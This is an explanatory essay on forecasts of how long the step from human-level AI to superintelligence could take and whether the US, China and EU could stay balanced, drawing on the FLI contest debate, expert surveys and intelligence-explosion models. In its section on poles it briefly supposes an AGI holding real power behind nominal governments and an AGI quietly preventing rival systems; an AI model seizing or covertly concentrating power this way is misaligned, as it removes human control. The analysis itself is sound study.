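# How long a transition to advanced AI would take, and whether the United States, China and the European Union could stay in balance through it

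## What is being forecast, and why do length and balance belong together?

The transition to advanced AI is the period between the first AI systems that match people at most cognitive work and the wide deployment of systems that far surpass them. Forecasts of its length range from months to decades. A related question is whether the United States, China and the European Union could stay in rough balance throughout it. The rules of a 2022 public contest included an answer to both questions, and the argument that followed raised most of the relevant issues.

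### A contest that assumed the outcome

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of a plausible and hopeful future with advanced AI. According to its *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams from 44 countries took part. Every entry had to describe a 2045 in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) had existed for at least five years and AI was transforming the world sector by sector. The US, the EU and China had to have kept "a steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium", with India, Africa and South America rising behind them and no major war or other global catastrophe. Entrants wrote a year-by-year history from 2022 and explained, among other things, how their world had avoided AI arms races.

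None of this was a forecast. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre explained that the organisers had made AI the one big change and kept the rest of the world roughly as it was, with three centres of power. He could also imagine a world government, or a world broken into many small powers, but he left both out to keep the exercise grounded. He acknowledged a tension between how powerful AGI would be and how familiar the world around it remained, and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job.

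Some readers thought that nobody could resolve it. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, one critic expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and with it a singularity, meaning technological change so fast that nobody can predict what comes after it. On that view, no story that followed the rules could be plausible. The same critic expected power to be more concentrated five years after AGI, so the three-way equilibrium seemed wrong too. A commenter called Czynski argued that even a slow takeoff would upset geopolitics, so the rules in effect required no takeoff at all.

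Aguirre replied that rapid takeoff is not guaranteed. He pointed to Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many forecasters, which at the time put the chance of a takeoff longer than 60 months at about 20%. A one-in-five chance is enough to rebut the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves a roughly 80% chance of a takeoff too short for the contest's world, unless the resulting systems somehow left that world recognisable. Aguirre did not claim that the scenario was the most likely, and he described the rules as a conservative exercise in varying one thing at a time.

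A commenter called kokotajlod made a different complaint. Kokotajlod did not object to asking for a good future, but pointed out that a good outcome depends on background variables that nobody can do much about, such as the speed of takeoff or the technical difficulty of controlling AI, and worried that entrants would set each one to its most convenient value. People asked in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID, kokotajlod argued, would have imagined a milder virus and better masks, and policies based on those stories would have failed. Kokotajlod thought entrants could fairly propose actions that were very hard to carry out, but should not assume favourable background conditions. Aguirre largely agreed, and one finalist later admitted to having played "on easy mode" by letting new institutions such as prediction markets spread without resistance.

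I would not put takeoff speed entirely among the things that nobody can influence, since governments and companies can choose to slow down.

  

Still, a history in which all of them slow down together needs an explanation of why they would, which is most of what a reader would want from it.

### The terms

AGI is AI that performs most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people do. RAND (2025), the American research organisation, uses nearly the same definition in a report written with the Centre for Future Generations, and the report describes AGI arriving between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, as plausible. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in another RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, don't limit the definition to cognitive work and refer to most economically valuable work across a wide range of domains. Language models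 drafted most of that report's text, and its human authors directed and checked the work. Yelizarova set a higher bar for the contest, requiring AI to be at least as good as a human at every task. Surveys of AI researchers use a similar bar, called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, though older surveys set a lower one.

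The stricter the definition of AGI, the shorter the period between AGI and what follows. A system that equals people at every task, including AI research, is already close to surpassing them, while a system that equals them at most tasks may have years of improvement ahead. One participant in the contest debate used this to defend the rules by defining "AGI" as whatever AI exists seven years before the singularity, so that a world five years into AGI still has two ordinary years left. This definition is legitimate, but it doesn't slow the pace of change.

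Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in virtually every cognitive field, and takeoff is the rise in capability from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to Sarma and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades to centuries, moderate if it lasts months to years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Other writers measure takeoff by how quickly the economy doubles. Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability through firms, governments and armed forces. The transition includes both takeoff and diffusion. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, superintelligence in 2032 and its wide deployment in 2045, the takeoff would have lasted two years and the transition fifteen.

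A pole is a state or union strong enough that no other can safely ignore it when planning its own security. A multipolar balance is a distribution of power among three or more poles in which none can dominate the rest. These definitions rule out some clever ways of meeting the contest's conditions. Kokotajlod asked whether the organisers would accept a world in which the AGI held the real power but left some decisions to Washington, Brussels and Beijing because humans wanted those capitals to matter. None of the three would be a pole in that world. Another suggestion was that the first AGI could quietly stop anyone else from building a second. That would not be a multipolar balance either, because the AGI's owner would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, whether or not anybody noticed.

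### Three stages and two correct forecasters

Dates for "AGI" often refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- **Capability existence:** an AI system with the given capability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Operational deployment:** companies and other users have built the capability into widely used products or workflows, but broad social effects have yet to appear.
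- **Onset of societal transformation:** AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast when it will transform the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. They disagree only if the researcher also expects the effects to follow at once, or the economist expects AGI itself to arrive late. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability. Some of that 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions, since Sarma and colleagues note that wording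 alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years.

The time between the stages is uncertain. Factories in the United States took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, although signing up for a chatbot changes much less than rebuilding a factory around a motor. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, in which case the record of older technologies would be a poor guide.

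Assessing the balance of power requires watching more than one stage. Economic weight and most military strength depend on deployment. But the ability to break into computer networks could matter while only one laboratory has it, and rivals might not know it exists. Fast takeoff with slow diffusion would produce this situation, because a few companies would make large gains internally and outsiders would see little of them.

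In 2026 AI systems were doing long pieces of skilled work on their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a human professional. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, and reached nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. By May 2026 METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but cautioned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. AI has also begun to contribute to its own development. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", though this is a company's account of its own product. This evidence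 comes largely from software work, where models are strong, so it does not settle whether AI can do most cognitive work.

### A stable balance and peace

The contest rules list the equilibrium and the absence of major war as separate items, and either can exist without the other. A distribution of power is stable if the relative strength of the poles changes little, or recovers after a shock, so that none comes to dominate. Peace means the poles are not fighting one another. In the eighteenth century Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia fought repeatedly, yet all five remained great powers. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 ended a two-power world without a war between the two.

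Advanced AI could produce either combination. One country might gain so large a lead that the others gave in without fighting, which would be peace without balance. Or a country might start a preventive war to stop a rival that was about to pull ahead, and the balance might survive because of that war. So even if nobody would dare to start a war, the three powers might not all remain, and policies that protect either peace or balance can endanger the other.

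### Why speed matters to the balance

If two rivals follow the same path of AI progress six months apart, the size of the leader's advantage depends on the pace. The leader is about 9% ahead if capability doubles every four years, but has twice as much capability if it doubles every six months and eight times as much if it doubles every two months. Faster progress makes the same delay a greater disadvantage and leaves less time to catch up, even though capability has no single scale in reality and does not convert neatly into power. A follower may also close the gap by copying or spying. Budgets, alliances and treaties take years. A government can imitate a rival, find allies or bargain if the rival gains on it over two decades, but most of those options disappear if the same shift takes six months.

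Expectations can cause some of this damage before any shift in power. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants responded to an AGI crisis on behalf of the US government. Those who believed that the first to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's normal processes. These exercises show how players reason in a given scenario, which is weaker evidence than how real governments behave.

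A slow transition carries its own risk, because the balance has to last longer. If the balance had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, to use an invented figure, the total risk would be about 4% over a two-year transition and about 33% over a twenty-year one. The two-year transition would be equally dangerous only if speed raised the yearly risk to about 18%, roughly nine times as high. That is possible, since relative power could shift much faster, but it does not follow from speed alone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI first, whatever course progress takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

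## How long do forecasters expect the step from human-level to superhuman AI to take?

Only a few surveys have asked directly how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it. Most forecasters estimate just when AGI will arrive. The answers to the direct question range from a few years to a few decades, and respondents had different starting points in mind.

### Surveys that asked about the interval

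Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports an early survey of 170 respondents, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Respondents assumed that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, then estimated the chance that machines would go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

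These figures can be converted into a length of time by assuming that the chance of reaching superintelligence is the same every year. A 75% chance over thirty years would then mean about 4.5% a year, and the cumulative chance would pass 50% after about 15 years. The same rate gives roughly 9% over the first two years, close to what the respondents said. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion would reject the constant rate, because they think most of the chance lies in the first few years.

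AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, later asked a similar question in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 738 respondents. It used a higher starting point, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to beat human workers at every task. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of HLMI. If the chance is the same in each year that this hasn't yet happened, the total reaches 50% after about 23 years. The endpoint was also higher than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which asked about most professions rather than all, so the results don't show that experts had become more cautious.

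The median respondent among the same researchers thought there was an "about even chance" that an argument for AI setting off an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Opinion was similar in the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would speed up tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

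That implies a faster transition than the 60% suggests. If progress became ten times faster within five years, the following 25 years would contain 250 years of progress at the old pace. Even odds of that leave only about ten of the 60 percentage points for all slower routes to vastly superhuman AI within thirty years. Respondents may not have connected the two questions. AI Impacts gave each person a random subset of questions, so many never saw both, and fewer people answered any one question than the headline sample suggests.

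AI Impacts ran the newest wave of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a sample of 1,580 after exclusions and a median HLMI date of 2042, five years earlier than the median in the 2023 survey. It reports median arrival dates but no median for the time from HLMI to superintelligence.

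### Does the 69-year gap measure diffusion?

The gap in the 2023 survey between HLMI (2047) and the full automation of labour (2116) seems to be another estimate of the transition's length, based on the time firms would need to adopt machines that already exist. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as depending partly on deployment, which encourages this reading.

The survey definitions don't support a long gap between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor. AI Impacts told respondents to the HLMI question in 2022 to "think feasibility, not adoption". For the 2023 survey, it defined full automation as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Neither milestone requires anyone to adopt the machines. And if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation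 they couldn't do. AI Impacts noticed this too, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*. He asks whether respondents really expect AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, for generations before it can automate every occupation.

The gap between the two dates is a difference between two groups who were asked different questions. No participant gave both dates, so probably very few of them expect such a gap. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that some participants were asked about tasks and others about occupations, and that the occupation group had also given later dates in earlier surveys.

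The gap has also shrunk faster than one would expect if it measured how long technology takes to spread. It was 105 years in the 2022 survey (2059 to 2164), 69 years in the 2023 survey, and 56 years in the 2024 answers (2042 to 2098). Researchers can't have learned in a single year that technology spreads 36 years faster than they had thought. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, the dates given a 10% chance were only ten years apart (2027 and 2037). That rules out a fixed lag of about seventy years, but not an uncertain lag that could be short or very long.

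Some of the gap may come from the statistical method. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts fitted a curve to each respondent's answers before pooling the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A date a century away can depend heavily on the shape of curve they choose.

Respondents who pictured a whole occupation may still have thought about laws, customers and trust, despite the instructions. The 2116 date could therefore partly reflect an expectation of slow adoption, but nobody can say how much. The gap comes mainly from how the questions were worded, and adoption data are a better guide to how AI spreads.

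### Forecasting platforms, modellers and panels

The Metaculus figure that Aguirre cited, about a 20% chance of a takeoff longer than 60 months, forecast the interval directly, but it dates from early 2022, before ChatGPT. Since then, according to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for AGI itself have moved from about fifty years away to about five. Metaculus also has a question that starts from "weak AGI", which a system can reach by passing a short list of tests. Forecasts from that point should be longer, because they include the time to get from weak AGI to AI that can do most cognitive work.

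The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures the transition from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In late 2025 the group expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Those dates suggest an interval of a few years. The step from AGI to superintelligence would be shorter still, because an Automated Coder need not match people outside software.

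The group revises these dates often. Its mid-2026 update moved them slightly earlier. In November 2026 it published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references. An earlier start doesn't by itself mean that the step from human-level to superhuman AI will be shorter.

Changes of method account for some of the movement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The press then exaggerated the delay. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the group complained that newspapers had compared its old modal year, the most likely one, with its new median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates,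 the median is later than the mode, so this comparison would show a delay even if the forecast hadn't changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and forecasters with strong track records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting when they said superintelligence was imminent. The experts still expected major advances. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Portfolio.hu reports that the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030.

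In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would arrive before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the strong forecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). By these forecasts, AGI is less likely than not to arrive by 2040, and superintelligence is even less likely. But someone who expects AGI in 2050 can still think superintelligence would follow within months.

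Researchers disagree about whether the step has already begun. In a small poll from October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, while 5.9% thought superintelligence did. At least 16% therefore believed that AGI had arrived but superintelligence had not. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough, compared with just over half for AGI. If that majority is right, current trends are little help in estimating how long the step will take, because nobody can extrapolate the date of a breakthrough.

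| Source | Asked | Respondents | From and to | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 experts | Most professions at a typical human's level, to far above every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI, to vastly better at all professions | 60% within 30 years |
| Rendall and colleagues, on the AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | AI ahead of people at most tasks, to tenfold faster technological progress | Over half gave even or better odds within 5 years |
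| Portfolio.hu, on the AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI; full automation of labour | Dates only: 2042; 2098 |
| Metaculus | Early 2022 | Site users | Length of takeoff | About 20% for more than 60 months |
| Irish Examiner, on the AI Futures Project | Late 2025 | The group's own forecast | Autonomous coding; superintelligence | Dates only: early 2030s; 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Expert panel and strong forecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | Dates only: 2050; 2047 |

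### How much weight the numbers can bear

Small changes in a question's wording can shift the forecast arrival date by ten to fifteen years, which is as long as the whole interval that Müller and Bostrom's figures imply. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which a milestone will reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The two sets of answers differ, although a person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both questions.

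The choice of respondents also matters. For its newest survey, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. According to Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues. Those company researchers may be the best informed about how far AI speeds up AI research, though they also have a stake in the answer. Better information might not bring agreement. Sarma and colleagues describe people in the same organisations, with similar training and the same data, who reach very different conclusions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all. On the expert panel, Murphy and colleagues attribute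 about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasters have no track record on this question to help readers decide whom to believe, because forecasts of the interval can be checked only after AI has passed both milestones. Forecasts of nearer events can be checked sooner. In 2023, for example, AI researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch. But being right about websites is little evidence that a forecaster can predict how quickly AI would improve once it did its own research.

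The temptation is to take two median dates and subtract one from the other. This generally gives the wrong answer, even when both dates come from the same person. Suppose a forecaster thinks these three histories equally likely:

| AGI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2050 | 20 years |
| 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| 2045 | 2046 | 1 year |

The median date is 2040 for AGI and 2046 for superintelligence, six years apart. Yet the median interval between them is one year, and the step doesn't take six years in any of the histories. Subtracting one median from the other gives the wrong interval because the two medians come from different histories. The difference between the average dates does equal the average interval, which is a little over seven years here, but surveys rarely report averages because a few very late dates can skew them.

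In real forecasts, the two medians may also come from different people, as with HLMI and full automation, or one may be conditional and the other not. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Someone who held both views would put the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, so their unconditional median would be later. Subtracting 2050 from somebody else's unconditional date for superintelligence would then give too long an interval.

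For the same reason, the AI Futures Project's dates don't establish a median interval of two to four years. Forecasters would do better to ask each person for the interval itself, with separate answers for AGI arriving in 2028 and in 2045. The answers could well differ, because a later AGI would probably have far more computing power from the start.

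## What would make that step take months, years or decades?

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by economic growth. On his definition, which AI Impacts reproduces, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, output would double over eight years before it first doubled within two.

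In the worldbuilding debate in *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, one participant estimated the time between AGI and a singularity if the economy doubled in eight years, then in two, then in half a year. An eight-year doubling means average growth of about 9% a year, roughly twice the rate at the time. If growth reaches 9% halfway through that doubling, four years remain before the two-year doubling starts, and two more pass before it ends. If "AGI" means the AI that exists when growth reaches 9%, the singularity comes more than six years after AGI, because the half-year doubling still has to begin. Under a stricter definition, where AGI arrives only at the start of the two-year doubling, the gap is little more than two years. Czynski replied that an eight-year doubling was implausible once AI had begun to improve itself.

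A takeoff can meet Christiano's definition of slow and still feel sudden. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* supposes that AI can substitute perfectly for people and that AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that year begins, AI produces about 1% as much as people do. If human output stays flat, total output then grows by roughly 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in successive years. The first four years add up to almost exactly a doubling, and a little growth in human output completes it, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet growth would look normal in the first year, and by the end of the fifth AI would be producing three quarters of world output.

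World output reflects diffusion as well as capability. To estimate how fast the systems themselves might improve, researchers model AI doing AI research.

### The feedback loop

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff estimated how quickly this could happen. If computers did the research that doubles computer speed, each doubling would halve the time needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and speeds would become infinite after four years.

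Solomonoff left out the possibility that ideas get harder to find. Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, published in 2023, was an early formal model of takeoff, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Much of the later work concentrates on software, because a developer can put a better program to work almost at once, while better chips need new factories. In its simplest form the software model is one equation:

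dS/dt = k · R · S^(1−b)

S is the level of AI software, measured so that when S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research work. R is research effort, k is a constant, and b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software, k · R · S^(−b). With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same and the growth rate falls as S rises. If b is 1, for example, the growth rate halves each time S doubles.

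Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so R is proportional to S and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(1−b). Growth speeds up if b is below 1, stays constant if b equals 1 and slows down if b is above 1. Researchers usually state this in terms of r = 1/b, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, so growth speeds up if r is above 1.

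Each doubling takes 2^(b−1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the totals are:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total | Twenty doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 89% | 2 months | 3 years | 4 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 119% | 2.4 years | 12 years | 82 years |

Ten doublings let the same chips do about a thousand times as much research. Nobody knows how many doublings separate AI that matches people from AI that far surpasses them, and the number matters most when r is low. A second ten doublings adds about a year at r = 1.2 and seventy years at r = 0.8.

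The length of the first doubling matters as much as r, because every total in the table scales with it. It could be short if automation suddenly enlarged the research workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how large that workforce might be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researcher-equivalents, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than existing systems, and it counts only labour, so it doesn't imply that research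 would go thousands of times faster.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument from growth rates. The cost of running AI systems was falling about tenfold each year, and the supply of chips to run them was growing about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. If these trends held until AI research effort equalled human effort, the combined total would be about 13 times as large a year later. But the trends come from a period of fast-rising investment, and the calculation doesn't show that they would continue.

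### Why acceleration need not become an explosion

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the equation would produce infinitely many doublings within about 4.6 years. Few researchers, if any, take this literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the infinity comes largely from treating improvement as continuous. In reality, a developer designs a system, trains it and then uses it to design the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however much each generation adds. A true singularity requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero.

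Growth can therefore keep accelerating without approaching a singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity, though an economist using the standard equation might conclude that it would do so on a particular date. Whether an explosion occurs depends on returns at every later level of capability, which nobody can observe in advance. Measurements over a limited period can be evidence for or against an explosion, but they cannot confirm one or rule it out without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

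Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. It would start at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI shortened the generation time. Once that time reached its minimum, progress would settle into a faster but steady exponential, then level off near some limit of the hardware, the training data or the design. The length of the transition would then depend on how fast the steady phase was and how high the limit was. The transition could be short even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, each year would bring a decade of progress.

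### Estimates of the return to research

To judge whether r is above 1, Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the subfields the 90% interval extends below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other.

Chan and colleagues also calculated what these values would mean after full automation, using averages across the three subfields and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent pace of software improvement. Each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, and after 17 months AI would be progressing ten times as fast as at the start.

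This result also depends on a second parameter, which describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. The average value used here implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most economists expect less than a doubling, since researchers duplicate one another's work, and Ord's version of the model allows at most a doubling. Keeping the same r but capping the effect at a doubling delays the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23. The conclusion depends much more on r being above 1.

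Estimates of r could be too high. Companies were rapidly adding chips over the period the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have needed the extra hardware. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains only at large scale, so a similar discovery might be worth much less with a fixed stock of chips. The estimates could also be too low, because most ignore improvements made after a model's initial training and treat smarter AI researchers as if they were merely more numerous. Chan and colleagues also note that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue.

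Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. An intelligence explosion needs fast progress in both. If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

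The first limit depends on the share of research tasks AI can do. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one task substitutes for another, AI that can do half of the tasks raises research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited chips, and AI that can do 90% raises it at most about 370-fold. Automating most research tasks could therefore raise output greatly well before AI can do all of them, provided there are enough chips to supply the labour.

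Tadepalli's central estimate of the return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both 95% intervals extend below 1. A software-driven explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, a share near half because the efficiency estimate is so close to the threshold of 1. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the fastest fifth had one. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The 49% also depends on the model, which leaves out any shortage of chips for training and experiments.

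### What could slow the loop

AI systems doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and that most of the rest went to experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips could propose many more experiments than they could run.

How much limited compute for experiments would slow AI progress depends on whether small experiments predict what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found a software-driven explosion isn't possible if the compute needed for a useful experiment grows in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't help then, because it would enlarge the training runs and the experiments by the same factor. But researchers already extrapolate successfully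 from very small models, and AI might get better at it. Settling the question would require data from the AI companies.

Training can also slow the step, because a large run can last three months or more. In the table above, the tenth doubling at r = 1.2 takes about two months, so a developer that retrained its model from scratch each time would fall behind the predicted pace unless each run produced more than one doubling. A developer can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by training more efficiently. Training time would make it hard to complete the step within weeks, but it does little to rule out a transition of several years.

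Some parts of AI research may also resist automation. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can turn an apparent explosion into a short spurt. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute for that process to almost nothing, training becomes at most twice as efficient. Further progress then depends on the other process, which AI does not help to improve. AI already does well at tasks with quick, clear measures of success, such as making a piece of code run faster, but seems likely to have more trouble choosing a new research direction. For the same reason, AI could become superhuman at programming and mathematics long before it is superhuman at most other work.

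Data could have a similar effect. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having models generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This is harder in biology, where fewer attempts can be checked quickly.

Outside software, researchers have to test ideas in the physical world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that choose hypotheses and test them one at a time. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses but couldn't run each test any faster. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in about 9 units of time when tests were quick, and in about 900 when each test took a hundred times as long.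 Luuk built this limit into the simulation, so the result illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. A better scientist can sometimes replace a year-long trial with a quicker measurement or a calculation, but reasoning can't make cells divide much faster. If superintelligence has to cover virtually every field, it has to cover many where knowledge comes from slow experiments. Forethought also expects smaller speed-ups in drug development and high-energy physics than in mathematics or computer science.

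### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

AI does much more of the work inside AI companies than it did in 2024. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

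These figures measure how much companies use AI, not how much faster they make progress. A company can merge eight times as many lines of code per engineer, as Anthropic reported for the period since 2024, without making eight times as many discoveries. When code is easier to write, people tend to write code they would previously have skipped. OpenAI's 100-fold increase also started from an unknown and probably small share. The increase does suggest that OpenAI found the work valuable, since it could have used those chips for experiments instead.

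Productivity figures are less dramatic and rely on people judging their own work. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Experienced programmers in a 2025 trial misjudged the effect of AI tools, which slowed them down.

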